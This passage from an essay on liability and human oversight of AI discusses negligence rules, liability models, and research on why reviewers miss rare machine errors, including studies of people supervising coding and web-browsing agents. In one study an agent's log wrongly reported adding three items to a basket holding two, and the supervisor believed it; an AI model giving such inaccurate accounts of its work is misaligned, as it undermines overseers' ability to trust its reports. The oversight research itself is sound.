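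To decide what is reasonable, Mayrhofer starts from a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Someone who omits a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the harm. The same precaution is a lighter burden for a wealthy market leader than for a start-up, so she would demand more of the leader. P depends partly on how differently the person and the machine reason. If they consider the same features of a case, they tend to make the same mistakes, so a more careful human check adds little. L is much larger for a mistranslated drug leaflet than for a mistranslated Christmas card.

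Precautions can also work against each other. Experience with a system helps people judge its advice, but experience with one that works well also makes them complacent. Mayrhofer accepts that courts will find such trade-offs hard to assess, and that victims usually cannot see how the AI system works, how the organisation runs or how its people work with the AI. Under her account, a patient would have to find out how the hospital ran its reading room. Supporters of strict liability can cite this as a reason to drop the inquiry into fault.

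In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary in the Harvard Journal of Law and Technology's Digest, Htin divides the duties between two kinds of company. Deployers, the companies that use a system, would be negligent if they assigned a person to check it without designing the job around human abilities. In high-stakes work, they would also have to show the operator when the system is outside the conditions it was trained for, and rehearse its failures with staff. For example, a court that uses software to predict reoffending might require judges to enter their own reasoning before seeing the risk score.

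Developers, who build the system, would have to show that it is robust. If it caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer negligent unless the developer could document that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. Deployers and developers would share a third duty, to monitor the system in use and report failures.

Htin prefers this scheme to strict liability, which could discourage innovation and make developers of free, open-source software pay for every misuse by strangers. The presumption goes some way towards strict liability, since the patient need not prove a specific mistake. But a developer with complete paperwork can rebut it, and the patient must then prove one after all. Htin also asserts that building in features which make a system understandable costs developers much less than oversight costs all their customers. That may well be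 true of a widely sold product, but the claim needs figures, which Htin does not give.

### A worked example of the least-cost rule

Economists who study accident law usually want to minimise the total cost of accidents and accident prevention. From this goal, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi reasoned that the loss should fall on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

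The following example is hypothetical. A hospital's software checks prescriptions for dangerous doses, and pharmacists approve its verdicts. Errors that they miss injure 20 patients a year, and each injury costs $50,000, so the expected harm is $1 million a year. There are two ways to reduce it:

- The pharmacists could recalculate every high-risk dose. This would prevent 30 percent of the injuries, saving $300,000, and take time worth $200,000.
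- The hospital could redesign the screen to show the patient's weight and kidney function beside the dose. This would prevent 60 percent of the injuries, saving $600,000, and cost $250,000 a year.

| Choice | Harm that remains | Cost of prevention | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Extra effort only | $700,000 | $200,000 | $900,000 |
| Redesign only | $400,000 | $250,000 | $650,000 |
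| Both | $280,000 | $450,000 | $730,000 |

The redesign alone is cheapest, so the hospital should bear the loss. Adding extra effort would save another $120,000 but cost $200,000.

Suppose the redesign costs $800,000 instead of $250,000, because the vendor will not change the screen and the hospital would have to replace the software. Redesign alone then costs $1.2 million in total, and both measures together cost $1.28 million. Extra effort alone is cheapest at $900,000, so on a simple reading of the rule the pharmacists should bear the loss.

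That reading leaves out that the hospital employs the pharmacists. A hospital that pays for every injury has a reason to choose the cheapest row of the table in both versions. If extra effort is the best measure, it can hire more staff and tell them to recalculate the doses. The pharmacists cannot buy a new screen, and they could hardly pay $700,000 a year for the injuries that remain. This is a strong argument for the fourth position, but it depends on the hospital being able to tell whether the pharmacists are recalculating or just clicking through.

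The example also shows how the fourth position differs from negligence. In the first version, a hospital that refuses to redesign the screen fails Learned Hand's test, because $250,000 is less than $600,000. After the redesign, eight injuries a year remain that no worthwhile precaution in the table would prevent. Those eight patients bear their own losses under a negligence rule, whereas enterprise liability requires the hospital to compensate them.

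### Models in which the parties cannot see each other's care

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, study a case in which care is partly hidden. Their "AI operator", more clearly called "the professional", is someone such as a physician, lawyer or architect who chooses to use an AI system, not an employee assigned to check its output.

The professional chooses between a safe option and a risky one, such as an established drug and an operation. The risky option benefits her, but in bad circumstances it harms someone else by more than she gains. The AI advises her on whether the circumstances are good, but when it hallucinates, its advice is no better than a coin toss. She can pay to check the advice, but a check only sometimes exposes a hallucination. The AI's developer can spend money on accuracy, but the professional sees only the general standard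 of the technology, not what this developer has spent. De Chiara and colleagues also assume that the professional and the developer can both afford to compensate victims and do not shift liability between themselves by contract.

If the professional is liable, she bears the whole cost of a bad decision, so she checks exactly when checking is worth it to society. The developer spends nothing on accuracy, because customers who cannot see an improvement will not pay more for it. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but this distorts the professional's incentives. When the activity is high-risk and she cares little about her reputation, she follows every favourable recommendation without checking. If she cares more about her reputation, she may check too often, or avoid the risky option when she should take it.

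De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the professional liable can be better than making the developer liable only if it induces her to monitor the AI. If she would not check even when liable, the rule sacrifices the developer's investment without increasing monitoring. Once the technology's baseline accuracy is high enough, making the developer liable is always better. They compare the rules by the two parties' combined profits, which match social welfare as long as damages fully cover the harm.

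If we put the numbers from one of their illustrations into their formulas, a liable professional keeps checking the AI's answers until about 89 percent of them rest on sound information. But developer liability becomes the better rule at about 65 percent, because above that level the gain in accuracy outweighs the lost checking. The numbers are invented, so these percentages are not estimates for any real product.

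They also consider a compromise in which the professional pays unless she checked, in which case the developer pays. This further narrows the case for making her liable outright. But a court must be able to verify that she checked, and she may do useless checks just to escape liability. People in hospitals and law firms already sign forms for this reason.

Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) start from a different result in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, a working paper from the French research centre CRESE. Their "human operator" also buys the AI. If she judges its accuracy correctly, making her fully liable leads both her and the manufacturer to take the right amount of care. She will pay more for a more accurate system because it reduces her liability, so the manufacturer has a reason to improve accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues get the same result when buyers in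 their model can see the system's accuracy. The two models differ mainly in how much the buyer knows.

Obidzinski and Oytana then suppose that the user overestimates the AI, which is their version of automation bias. She puts too little effort into her own judgment, and the manufacturer exploits her mistake by making the system less accurate than it should be, or more accurate than it should be when her confidence grows faster than the true accuracy. Shifting part of the liability to the manufacturer can help, but it also reduces the user's incentive to be careful. In some cases it helps because the manufacturer makes a less accurate system and the user compensates by trying harder.

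Neither model includes an employee. A hospital buys the software and sets the pace of work, so it is more like the models' liable user than its radiologist is. The results therefore apply mainly to dividing the loss between hospital and vendor. They offer little support for making the radiologist pay, since both models assume that whoever is liable has enough money to cover the loss.

### Careless operators and higher prices

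Critics say that operators who never pay will take less care. This is plausible, and De Chiara and colleagues find the same effect when the professional can pass her liability to the developer. An employer can restore some of the incentive to take care through training, discipline or dismissal, but it can monitor a pharmacist's hours more easily than her attention.

Handling the matter internally can also be worse for the operator than a trial. The manager who set the workflow may decide whether she was careless, with no independent judge and no duty to show her the records. A company that pays for every miss has a reason to improve its workflow, but dismissing someone after each one may be cheaper. Supporters who want to protect operators therefore need rules about what an employer may do to an operator after a miss, including whether it may recover the money from her.

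Critics also object that the organisation will pass the cost on to its customers. Supporters mostly accept this and see it as an advantage. Mayrhofer cites Calabresi's point that a loss is easier to bear when many people share it. If the hospital in the example handles 500,000 prescriptions a year, the $400,000 of harm that remains after the redesign comes to 80 cents a prescription. Without compensation, eight patients would bear $50,000 each.

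Cost is a more serious objection when the organisation is small or the activity is safer than its alternative. One large claim may bankrupt a start-up, leaving the victim unpaid unless the law requires the company to carry insurance. Insurance can also encourage prevention, as Htin notes, if premiums fall when a company adopts a safety measure. If a hospital must pay for every miss when it uses software, but only for negligent misses when it does not, it might reject software that would save lives. Applying the same rule to all scan reading would remove that incentive but would require a far larger change in the law.

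### Payment without a public finding

Some victims want more than money. The families in the Air France case cared much more about the conviction than the fine. If a hospital can pay without anyone asking what went wrong, the family may never learn whether the radiologist was rushed or the software had failed the same way before.

Thompson objects to holding *only* the organisation responsible, because this excuses individuals who were partly at fault and weakens their incentives. His example is the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks. It deliberately blamed no individuals, and critics accused it of adopting a "no fault" theory of government. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart".

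Supporters can reply that paying victims does not prevent an investigation. In Tempe, Uber settled with the family long before the NTSB published its findings. But the NTSB investigates few accidents outside transport, and after most missed errors a lawsuit is the only inquiry. If organisations had to pay victims quickly regardless of fault, a separate body would need to examine serious cases and publish its findings.

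Thompson also proposes that organisations appoint particular people to watch for flaws in how the work is arranged and to recommend changes. These people would need enough independence to resist pressure and enough inside knowledge to foresee problems. He admits that the two are hard to combine, because people who know an organisation well tend to have friends in it. After a disaster, it would at least be clear whose job it had been to find the flaw.

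## Can a careful person catch rare machine errors?

An investigator applying the substitution test needs to know how often comparable people miss the same kind of error. Psychologists have measured how often people miss things, mostly by asking volunteers to search pictures for hidden objects and more recently by planting mistakes in the work of AI systems. Their results suggest that careful people catch many rare errors but can't be relied on to catch any particular one, and that the share they miss depends at least as much on the kind of error as on the person.

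### Why people miss rare errors

People who watch for something that seldom happens get worse at it as the watch goes on. Psychologists call this the *vigilance decrement*, and it is the reason for the half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited. It matters most for signals that come and go, such as a hazard in front of a safety driver. Rarer signals are also harder to catch. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, volunteers watched a screen of colour-changing circles and pressed a key whenever one turned green. Each stayed green for two seconds. The volunteers missed a larger share of the green circles, and reacted more slowly, when 10 appeared in a 15-minute session than when 60 did.

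Radiologists and code reviewers have an easier task in one respect than participants in the older vigilance experiments, because the scan or the code stays in front of them until they move on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes this point about medical screening. Even so, according to *Understanding face matching*, people who compare pairs of photographs can get worse over a long session at noticing that two photos show different people, while they remain about as good at recognising two photos of the same person. Time pressure and lack of sleep also make mismatches harder to detect.

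The *low-prevalence effect* is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) summarise a leading explanation in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets are rare, the explanation goes, people need more evidence before calling something a target, and they give up searching sooner.

An operator who checks a machine sees its answer before forming a view. If the answer is nearly always right, accepting it is usually the quickest way to be right. Carragher and Hancock (2022) gave people the decisions of a simulated face-recognition system that was correct more than 90 percent of the time. In one version, the system made mistakes only on pairs of faces that people found easy, with human accuracy above 89 percent. Participants often failed to correct those mistakes, so the difficulty of the faces can hardly explain the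 misses. They also overruled many of the system's correct decisions, so they weren't simply accepting everything.

### Seeing an error and being willing to report it

Signal detection theory separates two reasons for a miss. *Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs. The *response criterion*, written c, measures how much evidence the person wants before reporting an error. When c is 0, the person has no bias either way, and when c is positive, the person is biased towards not reporting an error.

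The theory assumes that every output gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it looks. These impressions form one bell curve for correct outputs and another, centered d′ standard deviations higher, for faulty ones. The curves overlap, so wherever the reviewer sets the threshold for flagging an output, some faulty outputs fall below it and some correct ones above it. If the threshold is c standard deviations above the midpoint between the two centers, the reviewer misses a share Φ(c − d′/2) of the errors and wrongly flags a share Φ(−c − d′/2) of the correct outputs, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x.

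Here are three invented reviewers who each check 1,000 outputs, 10 of which are wrong:

| Reviewer | d′ | c | Errors missed, out of 10 | Correct outputs flagged, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans neither way | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 157 |
| Expects to find nothing | 2 | 0.75 | 4.0 | 40 |
| Expects to find nothing, but is more skilled | 3 | 0.75 | 2.3 | 12 |

The first two reviewers are equally good at telling correct outputs from errors, yet the second misses more than twice as many errors. Caruso and colleagues describe a consistent finding that rarity has this effect mainly by shifting people's criterion, not by making them less able to see the target.

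The second reviewer is not obviously careless. She raises 117 fewer false alarms and misses 2.4 more errors, which is a sensible trade unless a miss is nearly 50 times as bad as a false alarm. It often is, for example when a miss leaves a cancer undetected and a false alarm leads only to a second scan. But the organisation strongly influences her criterion, which is how much evidence she needs before she flags an error. An insurer that marks its claims reviewers down for every override raises their criterion, and can expect them to miss more errors even though their eyesight and judgment have not changed.

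### How much rarity matters

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues published the experiment that made the low-prevalence effect well known. Volunteers searched for tools among other objects in a simplified version of airport baggage screening. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that they missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites laboratory miss rates of 40 percent or more among untrained people when at most one case in ten contained a target.

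Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Part of the gap may be because players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like. Operators also have few chances to learn what a machine's rarest faults look like.

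Checking identity documents is closer to the work of approving outputs. Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger asked people to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants missed mismatches about twice as often when they made up 10 percent of the pairs as when they made up 50 percent. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, report that the miss rate rose from a quarter to nearly half, while *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching* says it rose from 20 to 45 percent.

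But that paper also lists two studies of identity checks, from 2010 and 2017, in which rarity made no difference. In the 2010 study, people detected mismatches equally well whether they made up 2 percent or 50 percent of pairs.

Feedback may explain some of the disagreement. Caruso and colleagues describe recent experiments, including one on road hazards and one on abnormal blood cells, in which rarity made people more reluctant to report a target only if they learned after each case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. A safety driver gets it every second the road stays clear, but a claims reviewer may never learn which refusals were wrong. Experiments with constant feedback could therefore overstate how far rarity alone affects work like claims review.

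### When the machine is nearly always right

Machine errors can be rare even when targets are common. A radiologist with very good software might see many tumours but few that the software has missed. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) varied how often the machine made errors. Volunteers looked at cloudy grey images, each with ten letter-like shapes, and decided whether one of the shapes was a perfect T. The rest were Ls that looked much like Ts. Without help, people found about 74 percent of the Ts.

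In the next experiment, which had 208 people in the final analysis, a pretend AI model drew a blue box around any shape it took for a T. The researchers set its accuracy between 50 and 95 percent and warned participants that it might sometimes be wrong. Participants' overall accuracy rose with the model's, from 87 to 97 percent. But when the model overlooked a T, they found it less often than people who had worked without a model. When the model boxed an L by mistake, participants only had to look inside the box to notice. Nearly everyone noticed the mistake with the 50 percent model, but significantly fewer did with the 95 percent model.

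This drop fits the idea of automation complacency, but the evidence is weak. Each person with the 95 percent model saw only two of these easy mistakes. Three further experiments, using models between 70 and 90 percent accurate, gave mixed results, and in one of them people caught more of the easy mistakes when the model was more accurate.

In the first of these model experiments, a participant who never checked anything and answered "T present" whenever there was a box would have been right 67 percent of the time with the 50 percent model, because some of the model's errors consisted of boxing an L in an image that also contained a T. Real participants scored 87 percent, so their checking added 20 percentage points. With the 95 percent model, never checking would have scored 97 percent, the same as the real participants. They caught some errors but also rejected some answers that were right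 for the wrong reason, so their checking added almost nothing to their score.

What people believe about a machine also affects how well they check it. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) gave 94 people the predictions of a face-matching system that was about 93 percent accurate. They labelled it as 95 percent accurate in one block of the experiment and 70 percent accurate in another. Under the 95 percent label, the odds of a correct answer when the system was wrong were about a seventh of the odds when it was right. Under the 70 percent label, they were about a quarter. The label made no significant difference to overall scores, since the system was usually right, but it did affect how well people caught errors. A vendor that truthfully advertises high accuracy may therefore make its customers' staff worse at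 catching the mistakes that remain.

Mueller and colleagues asked participants to judge 160 pairs of faces, only 16 of which were mismatches, with help from a real face-recognition system that made no errors on the test. Participants rated each pair first on their own and again after seeing the system's result, and they knew the system had been over 99.9 percent accurate on similar pairs. Seeing the results improved their scores, but nobody reached 100 percent, which they would have done by always accepting the system's results.

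In a face-matching experiment, one group saw only the system's verdict, "match" or "mismatch", and another saw a similarity score. The first group leaned further towards answering "match", even in ratings they gave before seeing the system's verdict on that pair. The system made no errors, so the experiment cannot show how many errors people would have caught. It does suggest that a long run of one-word approvals can change how a person judges the next case, and the designer chooses whether the operator sees one word or a score.

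### Programmers reviewing a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on honest misses. In the study, 36 people each used an AI coding agent for six short Python programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and contained a fault that made the automatic checks fail in another two. In the remaining two, it contained a *silent defect*, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. Before handing the code over, they could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

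One task was to add up a member's charges, allowing for refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example did not expose the fault, and neither did a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund exposed it, because the code returned the full charge when the balance should have been zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a recorded outcome, or 39 percent. The other 43 went wrong at different points:

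- In 6 cases, the participant ran only the compulsory checks.
- In 23, the participant did more, but nothing aimed at a particular requirement. Some reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work.
- In 5, the participant tested for a plausible fault that was not the actual one.
- In 5, the participant produced a result that exposed the defect and did not realise what it meant.
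- In 4, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

People seldom suspected they had missed anything. In 34 of the 43 cases (79 percent), they rated their confidence in the finished code 4 or 5 out of 5, and average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

Someone who blames the operator can point to the first two groups, which make up 29 of the 43 misses. These participants had the requirements in front of them and did not test them. Skill also mattered, with beginners fixing 17 percent of the defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. A beginner who approves code that only an expert could check has made the kind of earlier choice that blame can be traced to. Participants also had some idea of how hard they had tried. The sixteen who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking as more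 thorough on the one they fixed, by an average of almost a full point out of five.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This difference seems to support the same side, but less strongly than it first appears, because some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect.

Someone who blames the designer can point out that in 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than the compulsory checks, so most of them were trying. Success also varied more by task than by skill level. Participants fixed 75 percent of the defects in the task about charges, but only 8 percent in one called Conflicts. If about eleven people in twelve miss a defect, the next person to miss it isn't to blame under the substitution test. Even the advanced programmers missed 43 percent overall. People readily identified the fault when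 the automatic checks failed and a comment explained the problem, so success depended heavily on whether the workflow alerted them.

Alertness also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people faced the latter sequence, so the difference may be partly chance, but it would fit with a single success being enough to restore trust.

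These percentages are a poor guide to how a real software team would perform. The seven advanced programmers faced only about 14 silent defects between them, so one more catch would have raised their rate by about seven points. Two-thirds of the tasks contained some kind of fault, and a reviewer who sees one fault in 500 changes might well do worse. On the other hand, the code did not matter to anyone. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked a serious one more. People also improved with practice, fixing 28 percent in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions turned out.

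Supervising agents that use a web browser is a different problem, because there is often no test to run. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Microsoft Research, reports three studies with 12 people each. In the first, employees of a large technology firm supervised an agent on three jobs at once. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes from a website, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant read and believed the agent's log, which listed three added items, although the basket contained only two.

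These counts measure how the person and the agent did together, so they are not miss rates. But they show that people with a full record of an agent's actions can still accept a wrong answer. Participants complained that the record was too long and repetitive to review. In the last study, the researchers tested a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

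### Trained professionals and real stakes

Most of the participants in these experiments were amateurs. Matzen and colleagues paid theirs two dollars, and overlooking a T harmed no one. A radiologist has years of training and a patient to think about, so laboratory miss rates may not apply to her.

The best evidence that rarity affects professionals comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. They added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a screening service's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 scans in one session, where half the cases were cancers. The miss rate was 30 percent in the clinic and 12 percent in the session. The radiologists may also have looked harder in the session because they knew they were in a study. But both settings used specialists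 and the same cancers, and the miss rate was higher in the clinic, where the stakes were real.

Other professionals show the effect too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies of US airport screeners, and of drivers who overlook road hazards when these become rare. Years of experience don't always make people good at a job either. *Passport officers' errors in face matching* (White, Kemp and Jenkins, 2014) found that passport officers accepted 14 percent of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them, and that they matched faces no better than students did. But Mueller and colleagues mention exceptions. German passport officers beat novices in one study, and specialist facial examiners reliably do very well.

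Mueller and colleagues also suggest that border officers might be less inclined to answer "match" than their volunteers were, because the officers know the harm a missed impostor can do. That is plausible, but signal detection theory implies that officers who only become more willing to answer "mismatch" will stop more innocent travellers as well as more impostors. To catch more impostors without stopping more innocent travellers, they would have to get better at telling faces apart, and fear of the consequences may not help with that.

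Researchers also cannot easily study errors as rare as those of the best machines in a laboratory. If a machine is wrong once in 10,000 cases, a volunteer would have to check 200,000 cases to see 20 errors. Researchers therefore use error rates of 1, 5 or 10 percent and have to guess how people would perform at lower rates. The trend in most of their results suggests that people would miss a larger share of rarer errors, but nobody knows how much larger.

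### Ten misses a year

Suppose a reviewer encounters 100 machine errors a year and has a 90 percent chance of catching each one, which is far better than any group did in the coding study. She will miss about 10 a year on average. If her misses are independent, her chance of catching all 100 is 0.9^100, or about 3 in 100,000.

Greater skill delays a reviewer's first miss but seldom prevents it. A reviewer who encounters 100 machine errors a year and misses 1 percent of them has a 37 percent chance of a perfect year, but over a 30-year career she will miss about 30 of 3,000 errors. Even if she misses only one error in 1,000, she has a 95 percent chance of missing at least one before she retires. No realistic amount of care will satisfy an employer who demands that a reviewer never miss anything.

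The assumption that misses are independent is roughly right for simple searches. *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people saw the same images twice. If misses are due to chance alone, a person who misses 10 percent of targets will miss the same target both times in only 1 percent of cases. If misses happen because some targets are especially hard to see, the person should miss the same ones again. When people searched for a T among Ls, most misses were due to chance. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* (Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe, 2026) adds that every search task produces some misses through "random bad luck", and that some tasks also produce misses because a particular target is hard.

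The substitution test, which asks whether a comparable colleague would probably have caught the error, works poorly for random misses. A colleague would have caught such an error nine times in ten, so the test counts against the reviewer, even though each of her colleagues also misses ten errors a year and would fail it just as often. The test works well for a defect like the one in Conflicts, which nearly everyone misses. For errors that people usually catch, it is fairer to ask whether this reviewer misses more of them than her colleagues do.

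A single miss is weak evidence that a reviewer is careless. Suppose one reviewer in five is careless and misses 30 percent of errors, while the others are careful and miss 10 percent. If we know only that a reviewer missed a particular error, the probability that they are careless rises from 20 percent to about 43 percent, so they are still more likely to be careful. Lawyers may nevertheless treat the miss as proof of carelessness, because the error looks obvious once someone has pointed it out. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, note that people reliably miss 5 to 10 percent of clearly visible Ts, and that radiologists can be sued for missing cancers that are visible in retrospect.

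None of this excuses an operator who stopped watching, as the safety driver in Tempe did if the NTSB is right. Direct evidence of what the operator was doing can show carelessness, which the missed error alone cannot.

Chance also decides which misses do harm. If one missed error in 50 injures someone, then out of 100 equally careful reviewers who each miss ten errors in a year, about 18 would cause an injury that year. Philosophers call this *moral luck*, a term Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made famous in the 1970s. Nagel compared a driver who has neglected his brakes and kills a child with an equally negligent driver who happens to meet no child. People blame the first driver much more, although neither controlled whether a child was in the road.

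If luck should make no difference to blame, the reviewer's ten misses should be judged alike. A capacitarian might blame her for all ten, because she could and should have noticed each error. That view is consistent, but it makes all her colleagues equally blameworthy and gives the employer no reason to discipline only the person whose miss hurt somebody. If she tried equally hard on all 100 errors, it is also hard to say what she did wrong on those ten occasions. Unlike her luckier colleagues, though, she owes an explanation to the person who was hurt.

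Luck matters much less for a large organisation. A company with 50 such reviewers can expect about 500 missed errors and ten injuries a year, and it will almost certainly have at least one injury every year. It cannot treat the injuries as bad luck, as an individual reviewer can, though it may have had no better workflow available.

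## What reduces missed errors: accountability or redesign

Suppose a company's reviewers miss errors that injure ten people a year. The company can try to reduce the injuries by holding reviewers accountable for what they approve, hoping they will check more carefully, or by changing the workflow. The argument that operators should be blamed because blame makes people careful depends on accountability reducing missed errors. People who think careless operators deserve blame whether or not it has this effect should still want to know if it protects anyone.

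### Telling people they will have to explain themselves

Psychologists usually make people accountable in an experiment by telling them beforehand that they will have to justify their performance to someone. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick did this in 2000 with students who monitored a simulated flight using an imperfect automated aid. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 undergraduates a simulated combat task and an aid that was right 60 or 80 percent of the time. In a thesis that reviews this small literature, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) reports that accountability reduced errors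 in that study too.

Airline pilots did not respond in the same way. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights with chances to make both kinds of error, and varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance. Varying accountability made no significant difference. Looking back through the data, however, the researchers noticed that pilots who said they felt accountable behaved differently. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable were significantly more likely to verify that the automation was working correctly, and made significantly fewer errors.

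The experiment does not establish that airlines should make their pilots feel more accountable. A conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check the instruments, without either causing the other. A pilot who has just spent a flight double-checking everything may also be more willing to report feeling accountable. The researchers tested for a causal effect by deciding which pilots were accountable, and they found none.

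That result is also limited because pilots already answer to an airline and a regulator, and may die if they miss something. Being told by a researcher in a simulator that they are accountable adds little. The most important question for defenders of blame is whether pilots would check less if nobody ever held them responsible, and the experiment doesn't answer it.

In an experiment by Wilkins, forty people played a computer game in which they shared resources with an automated agent, with no authority figure in the room. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in their own and the agent's scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Believing that nobody is collecting data also gives people less reason to try, so the comparison may exaggerate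 what accountability would add to ordinary work.

A weaker measure is to remind people that the decision is theirs, as many contracts and sign-off forms do. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested this on people who selected job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. The researchers told one group that it was responsible for the decision, told another that the system could make errors, and gave a third only general information. The group told about errors checked the system's recommendations more intensively. The researchers had expected the reminder of responsibility to increase checking too, but it did not. Participants who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants, but that is again a correlation.

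### Answering for the check or for the result

Under *process accountability*, a reviewer has to explain how she checked a case, and a good explanation protects her even if she missed an error. Under *outcome accountability*, only the result counts. Most researchers who study judgment prefer process accountability because they worry that people who expect to be judged on results become anxious, think less carefully and stick with decisions that are already failing.

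After an accident, people are usually blamed for the outcome, and only after they have made their decisions. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which concluded that accountability generally helps most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know who their audience will be. A radiologist may know that she will have to satisfy the hospital's lawyers, and can prepare by filling in the right form.

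The evidence for process accountability is not strong either. In two experiments on judgment, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) asked participants to justify their answers on randomly chosen trials. The requirement made participants less confident but did not change their accuracy or how they reached their judgments. A tougher demand, such as a hostile cross-examination, might have done more, but a form with a box for "reasons" is probably closer to what these participants faced.

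Outcome accountability has a further problem when misses are mostly due to chance. Punishing a careful reviewer for the one miss that injured somebody teaches her little about how to check, but she can protect herself by flagging more outputs. If fear moved the second reviewer in the earlier signal-detection example to the neutral threshold, she would catch more errors but also raise 117 more false alarms, which someone would have to handle. That may be a good trade-off in a cancer clinic, but she would be no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

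### Planting errors on purpose

If people miss errors because errors are rare, one remedy is to add some deliberately. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Mark Becker and colleagues at Michigan State University asked students to look for a T among Ls. Only one ordinary image in ten contained a T, and students got no feedback on the ordinary images. In some sessions, the researchers mixed in *probes*, extra images that always contained a T, and circled the T in red after the student answered. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary images in those sessions, and they rarely raised false alarms with or without probes.

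The gain was useful but moderate. In the fourth experiment, people looked for two shapes, one of which appeared in most of the probes. They found 70.5 percent of the ordinary targets of that shape without probes and 78.9 percent with them, so misses fell by more than a quarter. Probes helped even without feedback, which suggests that they work mainly by making targets seem more common.

The benefit barely extended to targets unlike those in the probes. When every probe contained a T, people got no better at finding an O. When a fifth of the probes contained an O instead, they improved a little. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had met most often in probes, which may explain this. This is a serious limit for people who supervise machines, because a hospital can plant the tumours its software missed last year but not a kind of failure that nobody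 has seen. Becker's team leave open whether varied examples from one category, such as weapons, would help people find other members of it.

They also list earlier attempts to overcome the effect of rarity:

- An eye tracker showed people which parts of the image they had not looked at yet. They did not search more thoroughly, and rarity hurt them as much as before.
- Making people wait before they could answer did not remove the effect, and neither did showing them half of the image at a time.
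- Filming people improved their detection overall but did not reduce the effect of rarity.
- Asking which item looked *most* like a target eliminated the effect, but this method picks something out of every image. When researchers added the question of whether that item really was a target, the effect returned.

People did better when they were filmed, but rare targets were still harder to catch than common ones. This result matters most for the argument about blame because being filmed is a mild form of accountability.

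Many countries already require airports to plant errors through *Threat Image Projection*, which inserts a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. In the United States, a screener whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must take remedial training. Becker's team cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. The performance data are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much the system helps with real threats.

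Threat Image Projection both changes the workflow and holds screeners accountable. It scores them on many planted threat images, so a manager can see who misses more than their colleagues, which a single real miss cannot show. This makes it fairer than waiting for an accident.

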